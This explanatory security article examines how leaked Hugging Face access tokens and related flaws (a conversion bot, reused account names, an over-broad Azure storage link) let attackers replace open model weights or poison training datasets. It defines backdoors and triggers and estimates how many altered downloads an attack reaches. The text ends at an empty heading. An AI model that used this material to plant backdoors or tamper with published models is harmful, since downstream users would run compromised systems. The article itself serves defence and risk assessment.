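# Leaked access tokens and tampering with training data and open model weights

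## How models and datasets are published, and what an access token controls

Machine-learning developers publish many of their models, and much of the data used to train them, in online model repositories. The main one is Hugging Face, a company whose site does for AI roughly what GitHub does for software. Anyone can download files from the public part of the site, but changing a file requires permission. A program usually proves it has permission with an access token, a secret string that lets it act as a given user within set limits. Anyone who obtains the string can do the same. If the token grants write access, meaning the right to add, change or delete files, its holder can replace a published model or dataset with an altered one under the original publisher's name.

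Security researchers have found many such tokens exposed publicly. The harm a token can cause depends on which files it gives access to, how other people's programs fetch those files, and how a changed file can affect a model.

A trained model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model performs its task. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them for anyone to download, and these models are said to have open weights. Each downloader then has a full copy, which the publisher cannot recall. If someone downloads weights that have been tampered with, that copy remains compromised even after the publisher repairs the original.

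### The size and ownership of Hugging Face

Hugging Face has been the primary global platform for sharing open weights since 2019, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025), which traced 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) that at the end of November 2026 the company counted more than 3 million public models, 1 million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces (small applications that run on the site). Users had created about 2 million new repositories in the first ten months of that year.

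More than 18 million people use Hugging Face, according to Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. Hugging Face (2026) put the figure for 2025 at 13 million in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face: Spring 2026*. Counts of its datasets differ. Huang gave 500,000, which matches Hugging Face's number for 2025 and is probably out of date, while the front page of Hugging Face's documentation gives 1.5 million. Hugging Face's summer and autumn reports both support a figure of about a million.

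Most downloads go to very few of these models. In Hugging Face's spring figures, the 200 most downloaded models, about 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. In the company's summer figures, which 华尔街见闻 reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), 1.5% of model repositories, or about 44,000 of 2.96 million, accounted for 99.2% of downloads. The share of models that are rarely downloaded is less clear. The spring report put about half of all models under 200 downloads, while the summer report put 85.6% under that threshold. Growth cannot explain the increase, because the share would have reached only about two thirds even if every model added since 2025 had found almost no users, so the two reports must have counted differently.

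The number of leaked tokens is a poor measure of danger, because most tokens that can change a model can change one that almost nobody downloads, while a handful can change one that a large part of the field depends on. Download counts are only a rough guide to how many people are affected, since Hugging Face notes that automated systems inflate them for small models. Those automated downloads still matter here, because a build system that fetches a model on every run will pick up an altered file sooner than a person who downloaded the model once last year.

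Hugging Face is still independent, but Nvidia agreed on 3 September 2026 to buy it for $12.93 billion. In late October, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI. As of 4 December the deal had not closed, and Nvidia was still aiming for the first half of 2027, subject to regulatory approval (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026). Whoever owns the site will set the token rules and security defaults for much of open-weight model publishing.

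### What a repository holds

The word "repository" does double duty. It can mean the whole store, and it can mean the folder that the store gives to each single model or dataset, with a recorded history of every change. A typical model's folder contains the following:

- The weights, in one or more large files. For the biggest models these run to hundreds of gigabytes.
- A configuration file, a short text that records the model's design: how many layers it has, how wide they are, which family of architectures it belongs to. Loading software builds an empty network from this file and then fills in the weights.
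- The tokenizer, which cuts text into fragments and gives each fragment a number, because the network works only on numbers. The field calls these fragments "tokens" as well. They have nothing to do with access tokens.
- For conversational models, a chat template. It arranges the operator's instructions and the user's messages into the single string of text that the model learned to expect in training.
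- Sometimes Python code, for designs that the standard libraries do not include. Code of this kind can run on the downloader's machine when the model loads.
- The model card, a page that describes the model, its licence, its training and its known limits.

A dataset's folder holds a dataset card and the data files (tables, lines of text, images, sound), which are usually split into separate portions for training and testing. The card's header can specify which files belong to which portion, so someone who edits the header can change what a training run reads without changing any of the records.

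All of these are artefacts, meaning any file or set of files that a training or deployment process uses. The tokenizer, template and configuration also affect how a model behaves in use, though public discussion of tampering tends to focus on the weights. These three are small text files that anyone with write access can change in seconds.

### Commits, revisions and what loads by default

Hugging Face keeps the history of each folder with Git, the version-control system that most programmers use. Each saved set of changes is a commit, identified by a string of 40 letters and digits. A revision is the folder as it stood at one commit. A branch is a movable label that points to the latest commit in a line of work. Visitors see the default branch, `main`, and programs load it unless their code specifies another revision.

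Git calculates the identifier from the folder's contents and history using a cryptographic hash, a function that turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly construct two different files with the same hash. For example, if one number in a 50-gigabyte weights file changes, the file's SHA-256 hash (a common type, 64 characters long) changes completely. Comparing hashes therefore shows whether two files are identical. It doesn't show whether the file was good to begin with, because a tampered model also has a valid hash. A hash also doesn't show who made the file, which requires a digital signature.

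Most programs load a model by name alone. The sample code in Hugging Face's *User access tokens*, the company's guide to the subject, does so too: it passes the library a model's name and a token, and no revision. With `transformers`, Hugging Face's widely used Python library, roughly this happens next:

1. Since the call names no revision, the library requests the files on `main`.
2. The server replies with the identifier of the newest commit on that branch.
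3. The library looks in a cache on the local disk. Files that it already holds in the same version it reuses, and any that are new or different it downloads.
4. It reads the configuration, builds the network and loads the weights.
5. A separate call fetches the tokenizer and the chat template by the same route.

The library never prompts the user to approve a new commit or checks whether the publisher meant to make it. The same line of code can therefore load different models on different days. Publishers like this arrangement because their corrections reach everyone without any effort from users, but an intruder's changes reach everyone the same way.

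A program can instead pin an exact revision by requesting it by its commit identifier, so that later commits to `main` do not affect what it downloads. Requesting a branch by name does not give this protection, because anyone with write access can move the branch by adding a commit.

### What an access token permits

Downloading a public model normally requires no token. A program needs one to read private repositories, to read "gated" models (those that users must first request access to), and to change any repository.

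A program attaches the token to its request, and the server looks up which user the token belongs to and what it allows, then carries out or refuses the request. Engineers call this a bearer token because holding it is the only proof of identity required. According to Hugging Face, a token can also replace a password when a user works through Git. A strong account password doesn't stop someone from using a leaked token.

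Tokens are stored on users' machines, in notebooks, in build systems and on servers. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*, when a user logs in from the command line, the software opens a browser page for approval and then saves a token, which renews automatically while the user keeps working. Software agents now add to the number of programs that need write access. 凤凰网 reported that in September 2026 about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face came from a client that identified itself as an AI agent.

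Hugging Face issues three types of token. A read token gives access to every repository its owner can read, including private ones. A write token also lets its holder change every repository the owner can change. A fine-grained token grants only the permissions its owner selects on specific resources, such as read access to a single gated model. When the company introduced fine-grained tokens in 2024, a Hugging Face post advised against using a write token to work with an outside organisation, because write tokens "can access everything you can access".

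A token labeled "fine-grained" can still grant broad access. Since July 2026, users have been able to create these tokens from presets, and Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) lists "Full Access" among them, along with "Read-Only", "Inference", "Write" and "CI/CD" (for automated build and release systems). Investigators assessing a leaked token therefore have to check its actual permissions.

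Companies and research groups usually publish under a shared organisation account. Each member has a role, and Hugging Face's *Access control in organizations* defines four. A member's personal token can act on the organisation's repositories only as far as both the member's role and the token's own permission allow.

| Member's role | With a read token | With a write token |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Read the organisation's repositories | Read them, no more |
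| Contributor | Read them | Also create repositories, and change those that the member created |
| Write | Read them | Create, change, rename or delete any of them |
| Admin | Read them | The same as for the write role |

Suppose an engineer with the write role in their employer's organisation creates an ordinary write token for a weekend project and leaves it in a public notebook. The token works on the hobby repository and on every model the employer has published, so the leak also exposes the employer's users. Hugging Face's *Tokens Management* describes the default policy, which accepts members' broad read and write tokens on the organisation's resources. Organisations on paid plans can set stricter rules or sort their repositories into groups with separate roles.

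### What an attacker might want

The simplest use of a stolen token is to steal private files. A company may keep unreleased weights or confidential training data in a private repository, and a read token is enough to copy them. Copying doesn't change the files, so it adds no commit to the repository's history.

An attacker with write access can also try to run code on the machines of people who download the model. The model is then only a way to deliver malware, which might be the same password-stealing program that criminals spread by email. Defenders have long experience with malware and can scan for it.

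Third, an attacker can change how the model behaves, which need not involve putting any code in the files. The downloader's computer is not infected, and the model loads and answers as usual, except that in some circumstances it gives answers the attacker chose. Nobody can see this by reading the weights, which are billions of unlabelled numbers, and a malware scan that finds nothing is weak evidence about the model's behaviour. These aims can overlap. For example, a coding model trained to insert security holes into its output may lead to a later break-in.

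Research on changed behaviour has its own vocabulary. The examples below all concern an imaginary program that sorts film reviews into favourable and hostile.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Altering training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants | Someone marks hostile reviews as favourable in a public dataset |
| Backdoor | Behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular signal | The program sorts correctly, except that it rates any review with a certain invented word as favourable |
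| Trigger | The signal in the input that activates a backdoor | The invented word |
| Attack success rate | The share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears | Of 1,000 hostile reviews with the word, 930 come out as favourable: 93% |
| Poison rate | Poisoned records (or tokens of text) divided by all records (or tokens of text) in the training data | 500 altered reviews in a dataset of 100,000: 0.5% |

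Poisoning training data is one way to install a backdoor, but either can occur without the other. Poisoned data may only make a model worse, or bias its answers on some topic for all users, without a trigger. An attacker who can overwrite the weights may install a backdoor without changing the training data. A token with write access to a dataset lets an attacker influence models that other people later train on it. Write access to a finished model lets an attacker affect everyone who loads its next revision.

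An attack success rate means little without a second figure for how often the same behaviour appears when the trigger is absent. A model that rated every review as favourable would score 100% for attack success, even though it had an obvious fault rather than a backdoor. The poison rate depends on whether it is measured in documents or text tokens. Suppose an attacker plants 1,000 documents of 200 text tokens each in a collection of a million documents that average 1,000 text tokens. The poison rate is 0.1% by documents but 0.02% by text tokens.

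## How access tokens leak and how many are exposed

Many access tokens leak because their owners publish them by accident. A developer stores a token where a program can read it, and later shares the file, log or packaged application that contains it. Thieves steal other tokens with malware on the machines where developers keep them. The owner may not notice either kind of leak.

### Tokens in code, notebooks and datasets

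The simplest way to leak a token is to write it into a program, which programmers call hard-coding, and then upload the program to a public site such as GitHub. Notebooks, a file format popular in machine learning, save a program's output alongside its code, so a token that the program once printed can stay in the file even after the author removes it from the code. Datasets can contain tokens too, because anyone who builds a training set from public source code also copies the tokens in it. Those copies stay online after the original author removes the originals.

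The owner of a leaked token has to revoke it, which makes the server stop accepting it. Deleting the token from the file isn't enough, because Git keeps earlier versions of the file and other people may already have copied them.

GitGuardian, a company that sells software for finding leaked credentials, counted 28.65 million new "secrets" (passwords, keys and tokens of every kind) in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Secrets for AI services rose by 81% to about 1.28 million. Some of these leaks come from bad instructions in popular setup guides for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. The guides often tell users to paste keys straight into a configuration file, and GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files.

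Coding assistants may also contribute to leaks. Secrets appeared in 3.2% of commits made with Anthropic's Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. GitGuardian doesn't treat this as a simple failure of the tool, since people still decide what to publish. Developers who use these assistants may also start more new projects and connect more services, which creates more chances to leak a key, so the comparison doesn't establish that the assistants cause the difference.

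About 28% of the incidents in GitGuardian's data began entirely outside code repositories, in workplace tools such as Slack and Jira. People paste credentials into these tools while trying to fix something urgently.

### Logs and container images

The standard advice is to keep tokens out of the code and store them with the hosting platform, which passes them to the program at startup, usually as environment variables (named values a running program can look up). The program can still leak a token by writing it to a log.

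In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) looked for such leaks on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope, three sites that host AI applications. Hugging Face showed the log button only to an app's developers, but any user could retrieve the logs of any public app another way. The researchers' software traced how stored secrets moved through each app's code and flagged 936 apps that appeared to write a secret to the log even though they followed the official guidance.

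The real number is probably much lower than 936. The researchers checked 500 of the 936 by hand and confirmed 94 leaks, or 18.8%. At that rate, the total would be about 176 leaking apps. Many false alarms came from apps that logged only the first few characters of a key, or logged the key only when a request failed. The paper still lists "936 credential leaks" among its contributions.

Few of these leaks would let anyone change a model directly, because Hugging Face masks its own access tokens in app logs. The most common secrets were keys for language-model services, cloud accounts and databases.

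However, some logs contained temporary tokens that open a running app for editing. An intruder who uses one can read the app's stored secrets, which may include a Hugging Face token. Gu and colleagues found 15 public apps exposed this way, out of 1,807 that had remote editing switched on. AutoTrain, Hugging Face's official app for training models, also logged these temporary tokens by default, and it asks for write access so that it can save the finished model. Users had made 32,678 public copies of AutoTrain, but an attacker could exploit the logged token only in copies with remote editing switched on. Hugging Face fixed several of the flaws that the researchers reported and paid them $2,369, but it had not yet fixed the log leakage when they wrote the paper.

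A company's logs can expose tokens to its own staff. LiteLLM (2026) maintains a widely used library for calling models from many providers. In March, it disclosed that one of its safety features could copy the header of a user's request, including any API key, into logs and monitoring data. Administrators and anyone with access to the monitoring system could then read the key.

Tokens also leak through container images, which package an application with the files and tools it needs to run the same way on any machine. Developers usually build on an existing image and inherit any token left inside it. Gu and colleagues found 357 different tokens in the images of Hugging Face apps and 393 in those of Replicate apps. An official Replicate app contained a Hugging Face token belonging to the Replicate team's own account, and the same token appeared in the images of 76 other apps, so a count of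 affected apps would record 77 leaks of a single token.

Tokens can also leak from the platform itself. In 2024, Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored for their Spaces.

### Theft by malicious packages

A developer who never publishes a token can still lose it to malware. Python programmers install ready-made packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), often without looking at the code. On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two altered versions of LiteLLM there. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describe roughly this sequence:

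1. Attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its build system.
2. Through Trivy they obtained a token that could publish new versions of LiteLLM.
3. They uploaded the altered versions straight to PyPI, bypassing the project's usual release process. The source code on GitHub stayed clean.
4. On the machines that installed these versions, the malware collected environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and other keys, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

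LiteLLM's list of targets doesn't include Hugging Face. But programs often read their Hugging Face token from an environment variable, so the malware would have collected those tokens too. Keeping a token out of the code doesn't protect it from malware running on the same machine.

LiteLLM said the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and counted more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more plausible, because at its estimate of about 1,700 LiteLLM installations a minute, 40 minutes would produce only about 68,000 downloads, even if every user had fetched the newest version. PyPI estimated that 40–50% of installations did so. The rest had specified a version and were not affected.

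Attackers can use stolen tokens to publish another malicious package, which steals more tokens. PyPI warned that this cycle will continue as long as attackers benefit from it. In data from one such attack, Shai-Hulud 2, which spread through software packages in late 2025, GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 compromised machines. About 59% of the machines were automated build systems, which often hold the credentials for publishing software.

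#### LiteLLM's second compromise

Attackers struck LiteLLM again in October, this time using a key the company had leaked. According to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), someone at the company committed a configuration file to a public repository on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key.

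On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The platform only needed permission to propose code changes, but the token gave full control of every repository. The attacker used it to extract more credentials from LiteLLM's build system, including two engineers' GitHub tokens.

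LiteLLM normally required an account tied to a physical device in its office to approve each release. That week, to speed up releases, it had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve one. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it. On 21 October LiteLLM's own system built, signed and published the malicious version. Jensen and Wang note that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the approval rule anyway.

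The security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals use such credentials to run AI services at the victim's expense. Inside LiteLLM's systems, the attacker also looked mainly for keys to paid AI services.

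None of these accounts of the two compromises describes an altered model or dataset. But both attacks show how an exposed credential can lead to a changed file that thousands of people download. In October, the attacker used a chain of stolen tokens to do this. The attackers' apparent motive was theft, and a thief who wants computing time may have no interest in changing a model, even with a token that would allow it.

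### What Lasso found in 2023

Whether a leaked Hugging Face token could be used to alter a model depends on the token's permissions. Lanyado (2023), in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, checked the permissions of leaked tokens in November 2023 for Lasso Security, which sells security products for AI systems.

Lanyado's team searched GitHub and Hugging Face for text in the format of a Hugging Face token. GitHub displayed only the first 100 results of a search, so the team split its query into many narrower ones. The team then submitted each candidate to a Hugging Face service that identifies a token's owner. The reply showed whether the token still worked, what it permitted, which organisations the owner belonged to and what the owner could do in each. The team used this information to list the models and datasets each token could access.

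| Stage | Number | Share of valid tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Valid tokens | 1,681 | 100% |
| Tokens with write permission | 655 | 39% |
| Tokens with write permission in an organisation | 77 | 4.6% |

The other 1,026 valid tokens could not change anything, though some could read private files. Of the 655 with write permission, 578 apparently worked only on their owners' personal repositories, leaving 77 that could write to an organisation's repositories. TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models* wrongly attributed the 655 tokens to organisations, whereas SecurityWeek's *Major Organizations Using 'Hugging Face' AI Tools Put at Risk* quoted Lasso's breakdown correctly.

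Lanyado reported that some of the 77 tokens gave full read and write access to the organisations behind three well-known families of open-weight language models: Meta's Llama 2, BigScience's Bloom and EleutherAI's Pythia. The team also had write access to 14 datasets, each with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month, and could access more than 10,000 private models. In all, the valid tokens gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, though many of the tokens did not allow changes there.

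The team created an empty model repository called "test" in Meta's Llama organisation to demonstrate its access. It did not report altering any existing model or dataset. The demonstration was weaker than it looks, because Hugging Face's current rules allow anyone with the contributor role to create a repository. The claim that an attacker could have overwritten Llama 2 rests on the permissions that Hugging Face's service returned, which are good evidence because the servers use the same permissions to decide what a token may do.

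The team also found a fault in an older type of token that belonged to a whole organisation. Hugging Face had retired these tokens and made its Python library reject them, but the check ran on the user's computer. After a small change to the library, the team could still read private files with the old tokens, and it downloaded a private Microsoft model this way. The tokens no longer gave write access.

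Lanyado notified the owners. Many of them, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, revoked their tokens and removed the exposed code the same day. Hugging Face stopped the retired tokens from reading files and told TechTarget that it had invalidated every token the researchers detected. It pointed out that users had posted the tokens themselves, and promised to offer finer permissions and to work with GitHub to keep valid tokens out of public code. Lanyado thought the company shared responsibility and should scan continuously for exposed tokens.

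The tokens in the study are therefore harmless now. Lanyado mentioned thousands of search results but gave no total for the candidate tokens, so readers cannot calculate from the study what share of leaked tokens still worked.

### Later counts

GitGuardian found that Hugging Face tokens leaked more than 130,000 times on public GitHub in 2025, about the same as in 2024. Public commits grew by 43%, so Hugging Face leaks per commit fell by roughly 30%. GitGuardian gave no reason for the drop. Developers may have become more careful, or automatic checks may have stopped more tokens before publication.

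GitGuardian also retested a set of leaked secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. The set covers secrets of all kinds, so the share for Hugging Face tokens could be quite different, particularly since Hugging Face can invalidate tokens itself, as it did in 2023. A secret can keep working even after its owner learns of the leak, as LiteLLM's master key did.

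The application survey by Gu and colleagues covered 972,546 public apps, nearly all of them on Hugging Face, using data from September 2024 to December 2025. Besides the log leaks, it found 3,418 different tokens in the code and container images of 4,846 apps, about 0.5% of those surveyed. Only 125 of the leaks involved Hugging Face keys. The most common type was private keys for RSA encryption, with 662 cases. Hugging Face already scanned uploaded code for secrets, and most of the tokens were in code on its site, so the scanner missed many of them.

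### Why the counts cannot be compared

The three studies searched different places and counted different things, so their figures, from 1,681 leaked tokens in 2023 to 130,000 in 2025, cannot be read as a trend.

| Source | What it counted | Where | Did it check that the tokens worked? | Did it check for write permission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanyado | 1,681 valid Hugging Face tokens | GitHub and Hugging Face, November 2023 | Yes | Yes |
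| GitGuardian | More than 130,000 leaks of Hugging Face keys | Public GitHub commits during 2025 | Not for this figure | No |
| Gu and colleagues | 3,418 different tokens of many types | Public apps on three sites, 2024–2025 | Not for this figure | No |

Lanyado counted tokens that worked at the time of the search. GitGuardian's figure covers leaks over a full year, whether or not the keys still worked, and may count the same key several times. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) makes a similar point about GitGuardian's figures for the previous year. The totals depend on which secrets the company's software can recognise, how it defines a secret and how it treats duplicates. Finding a secret also doesn't show that it worked or that anyone misused it.

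Leaked secrets can far outnumber working ones. Of the 24,008 secrets that GitGuardian found in Model Context Protocol files, only 2,117 (8.8%) were confirmed as valid. Lanyado's 4.6% can't be used to estimate how many of GitGuardian's 130,000 tokens are dangerous, because it is a share of tokens already found to be valid, and nobody has published how many of the 130,000 were valid. The share with write permission may also have changed since Lanyado's study, because Hugging Face has introduced fine-grained tokens.

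A leaked token can seriously harm a model's users only if it still works, allows writing, and applies to a repository that many people use. Of the three studies, only Lanyado's covers both whether tokens still work and whether they allow writing. It only partly covers how widely the repositories are used, by naming some organisations and counting 14 popular datasets. It does not count the popular models that the tokens could modify.

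Lasso and GitGuardian sell products that address the problem they measured, and six of the nine people who wrote *Your Space is My Zone* work at QI-ANXIN, a Chinese security company. These commercial ties are a reason to treat phrases such as Lasso's "groundbreaking research" with care, but they don't make the numbers wrong. Hugging Face's reply supports Lanyado's main finding, since the company invalidated the tokens and did not dispute that they had been exposed. Gu and colleagues published their software and reported how often it was wrong. GitGuardian's figure of 130,000 is harder for outsiders to check, because the company has not broken it down into unique, valid and writable tokens.

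Better totals would still be little help in judging the worst case. AI agents found only 14 tokens in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, too few to visibly change GitGuardian's annual count.

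## What an attacker with write access can change, and how the change reaches users

According to OpenAI, all 14 of those tokens had write access. With one such token, an attacker can commit a changed file to a model's default branch, and the next program that requests the model by name downloads the new version. By default, nobody else has to approve the commit.

### What the attacker can change

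The most direct attack is to replace a weights file. The attacker downloads the model, alters it and uploads the result under the old filename. The model's page looks the same except for one new entry in its history. The AI security company HiddenLayer points out in *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* that people can't compare two versions of a weights file by eye, as they would with source code. Software can find the differences, but the resulting list of changed numbers doesn't show what the change does.

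Changes to weights files are too common to cause alarm. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) covered 52,227 models and found changes to weights files in about a third of them, but changes to code files in only 1.6%. An attacker who adds a script to a model that never had one therefore risks more attention than an attacker who swaps the model's weights.

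An attacker with write access to a dataset can add, edit or delete rows. The changes affect only models trained on the altered version, and that training may happen months later.

An attacker can also publish something new under a trusted name, as Lanyado's team did with its empty test model in Meta's Llama organisation. No existing program would download the new model, but people looking for the company's latest release might. Many publishers put each new version in its own repository, so an unfamiliar model on an official account looks normal.

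Attackers without a token can imitate a trusted name instead. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that copied the model card of OpenAI's Privacy Filter almost word for word and installed data-stealing malware on Windows machines. The repository showed more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, though HiddenLayer called that number "likely artificially inflated" in an earlier version of its report.

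### Who receives the change

Programs that load the newest version receive the altered file first, such as build systems that fetch the model on every run and servers that load it when they restart. A running server keeps the old weights in memory until it reloads the model.

Some companies also retrain their models automatically. A scheduled job downloads the current dataset, trains a new model and puts it into service if it passes certain tests. If someone has altered the dataset since the last run, the new model learns from the altered rows, possibly without anyone having looked at them. Restoring the dataset doesn't repair that model, so the company also has to retrain it on clean data.

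Other developers build on published weights. *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (2024) describes the usual method, in which a developer downloads a general model, adds a small output layer for a particular task, and trains the whole network on their own examples. This training, called fine-tuning, starts from the downloaded weights and adjusts them, so an alteration can carry over into the new model. How much survives depends on the attack and the training.

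Volunteers and companies also make quantized copies, which store each weight with fewer bits so the model fits on cheaper hardware. Many use the GGUF file format. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a scan in November 2026 counted 226,310 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face.

Other platforms, including Google's Vertex AI and Kaggle, and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, offer models from Hugging Face in their own catalogues (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025, *Model Namespace Reuse*). Users of these platforms can receive an altered model without visiting Hugging Face.

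These copies don't change when the publisher repairs the original. Faisal reported that after Hugging Face disabled five malicious repositories in November 2026, one copy remained available on Ollama, a separate service for running models locally. The publisher can't change the copies and may not know who made them.

A copy of a model contains an alteration only if its maker downloaded the model while the altered version was online. For example, a quantized version made in the week of a model's release would not be affected by a change made a year later. An attack soon after release would probably do the most lasting harm, because people make the most copies then.

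### What works against the attacker

The repository's history records every commit with its date and the account that made it. A stolen token makes the attacker's commit look like the owner's, but the owner can recognise a change they didn't make. An attacker might try to hide the change by rewriting the history, but that would change the commit identifiers, so anyone who had noted an earlier one could detect the rewriting. A company that recorded the hash of a weights file can detect whether someone has replaced the file.

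Cached copies give limited protection, because a program that requests the newest version downloads any changed files. But investigators can compare the old copies with the changed files, and the owner can use the old copies to restore the model if the attacker has deleted the original.

Pinning a revision protects only users who did so before the attack. Someone who pins the newest commit during the attack will keep loading the altered model even after the owner repairs the default branch.

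### Estimating the number of altered downloads

A simple formula gives the scale of an attack. Let *d* be the number of times people and programs download the model each day, *u* the share of those downloads that don't pin a revision, and *h* the number of hours until someone discovers the change and restores the file. Then:

altered downloads = *d* × *u* × *h* / 24

Suppose a model has 120,000 downloads a day, close to the rate for one Google image model that HiddenLayer examined, which had 3.84 million downloads in a month. If 80% of downloads are unpinned and the altered file stays online for 72 hours, there would be 120,000 × 0.8 × 72 / 24 = 288,000 altered downloads, or 4,000 an hour.

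The 72-hour figure has some support from a real case. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes a fake model that someone uploaded on 27 March 2026 and a researcher reported three days later. The 80% figure is a guess. PyPI estimated that 40–50% of installations of the LiteLLM software package fetched the newest version. The share is probably higher for models because so much sample code loads them by name alone.

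Each kind of defence reduces a different term:

| Defence | Term it reduces | Change in the example | Altered downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 288,000 |
| More users pin a revision or keep their own checked copy | *u* | 0.8 to 0.4 | 144,000 |
| Most programs refuse files that lack the publisher's signature | *u*, counting only downloads that programs accept | 0.8 to 0.2 | 72,000 |
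| The publisher gets an alert for every commit, or a scanner catches the change | *h* | 72 to 6 | 24,000 |
| The leaked token works only on a little-used model | *d* | 120,000 to 10 | 24 |

If a token can change several models, *d* is the sum of their downloads, which is why narrow permissions matter. Signatures help only if the attacker can't also sign files. In October 2026, LiteLLM's own release system signed the malicious version. The table leaves out revoking a leaked token before anyone uses it, because that prevents the attack.

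The result counts downloads, not people affected, and one download by a company may affect all its customers. The formula also assumes a steady download rate and leaves out the fine-tunes, quantized copies and mirrors that people make from the altered file. For a popular base model, those could matter more than the direct downloads.

### Other routes to the same power

Researchers have found ways for an attacker to replace a model without a publisher's token, by using a trusted bot, an abandoned account name or a badly configured storage link.

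#### The conversion bot

Many older model files use Python's pickle format, which can contain code that runs when someone loads the file. Hugging Face developed a safer format called Safetensors, which stores only the model's weights, and set up a service to convert existing models. Anyone could request a conversion by entering the name of any public model. The service loaded the old file, converted it and sent the owner a pull request (a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject). The pull request came from an official account named SFconvertbot.

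In 2024 HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could take over this service by asking it to convert a malicious model. Loading the model ran the attacker's code inside the service, which also held the bot's access token. HiddenLayer confirmed that its code could run there and contact an outside server, but did not take the token. An attacker with the token could have sent pull requests to any repository on the site in the bot's name.

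HiddenLayer also built an imitation of the service on Hugging Face and found that changes to the running program persisted after it reloaded the page. On the real service, an attacker could probably have altered every model that people converted afterwards, and stolen the tokens of users who converted private models.

The bot's token gave less access than a write token, because owners still had to accept each pull request. But they had good reason to trust an official bot that offered a security improvement. The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then. Its pull request was the only one that the owners of the Google image model's repository had ever accepted.

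HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in that model. It left open whether someone had exploited the flaw earlier, and advised owners to check their repositories for changes to the weights.

#### Abandoned account names

A model's full name on Hugging Face consists of the account name and the model name. When Saraf and Balassiano investigated the site for Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, they found that anyone could register the name of a deleted account. The new owner could then upload a model under the old full name, and programs that still used that name would download it.

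If the original owner deleted the account, those programs would have stopped working in the meantime, which might have alerted their users. The danger is harder to notice if the owner first transferred the model to another account, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one and the programs keep working. Once someone else registers the old account name and uploads a model with the same name, the redirect stops and users receive the new upload without interruption.

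Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud platforms, Vertex AI and Azure AI Foundry. In both catalogues, they found models whose original accounts no longer existed. They registered one of those account names for each platform and uploaded models containing code that connected back to their own server. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the environments running them. They later removed the code. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim.

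They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans its catalogue daily and blocks models whose original accounts have disappeared. The general risk remained when they published in September. Pinning a commit should protect users against this attack, because the attacker's new repository has a different history, so a request for the old commit would fail.

Cloud platforms can have similar weaknesses. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* (June 2026) describes how an attacker could hijack model uploads to Vertex AI and run code in another customer's environment.

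#### Microsoft's storage link

Microsoft researchers published a set of image-recognition models through a GitHub page with a link for downloading them from Microsoft's Azure cloud storage. The link contained a type of access token that Azure calls a shared access signature. The creator of such a token can limit it to one file, to read-only access, and to a short period. The security company Wiz reported in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* that this token gave full control over the entire storage account until 2051.

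The link exposed 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers, and most coverage focused on that. Anyone with the link could also have overwritten the models. The model files were in a format that can run code when loaded, so an attacker could have infected the computers of people who followed Microsoft's instructions. The GitHub page's history would not have shown the replacement, because the models were stored elsewhere.

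The link first appeared on GitHub on 20 July 2020, and Microsoft disabled the token on 24 June 2023, two days after Wiz reported it. According to Microsoft (2023), its own scanner had already detected the link, but the company had wrongly marked the finding as a false alarm.

Microsoft concluded that the exposure created no risk to customers. Its public account discusses the private data in some detail but doesn't mention whether anyone checked the models for changes. Such a check may have been difficult because, according to Wiz, Azure records the use of these tokens in detail only if the customer has switched on logging for the storage account.

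### The Amazon Q case

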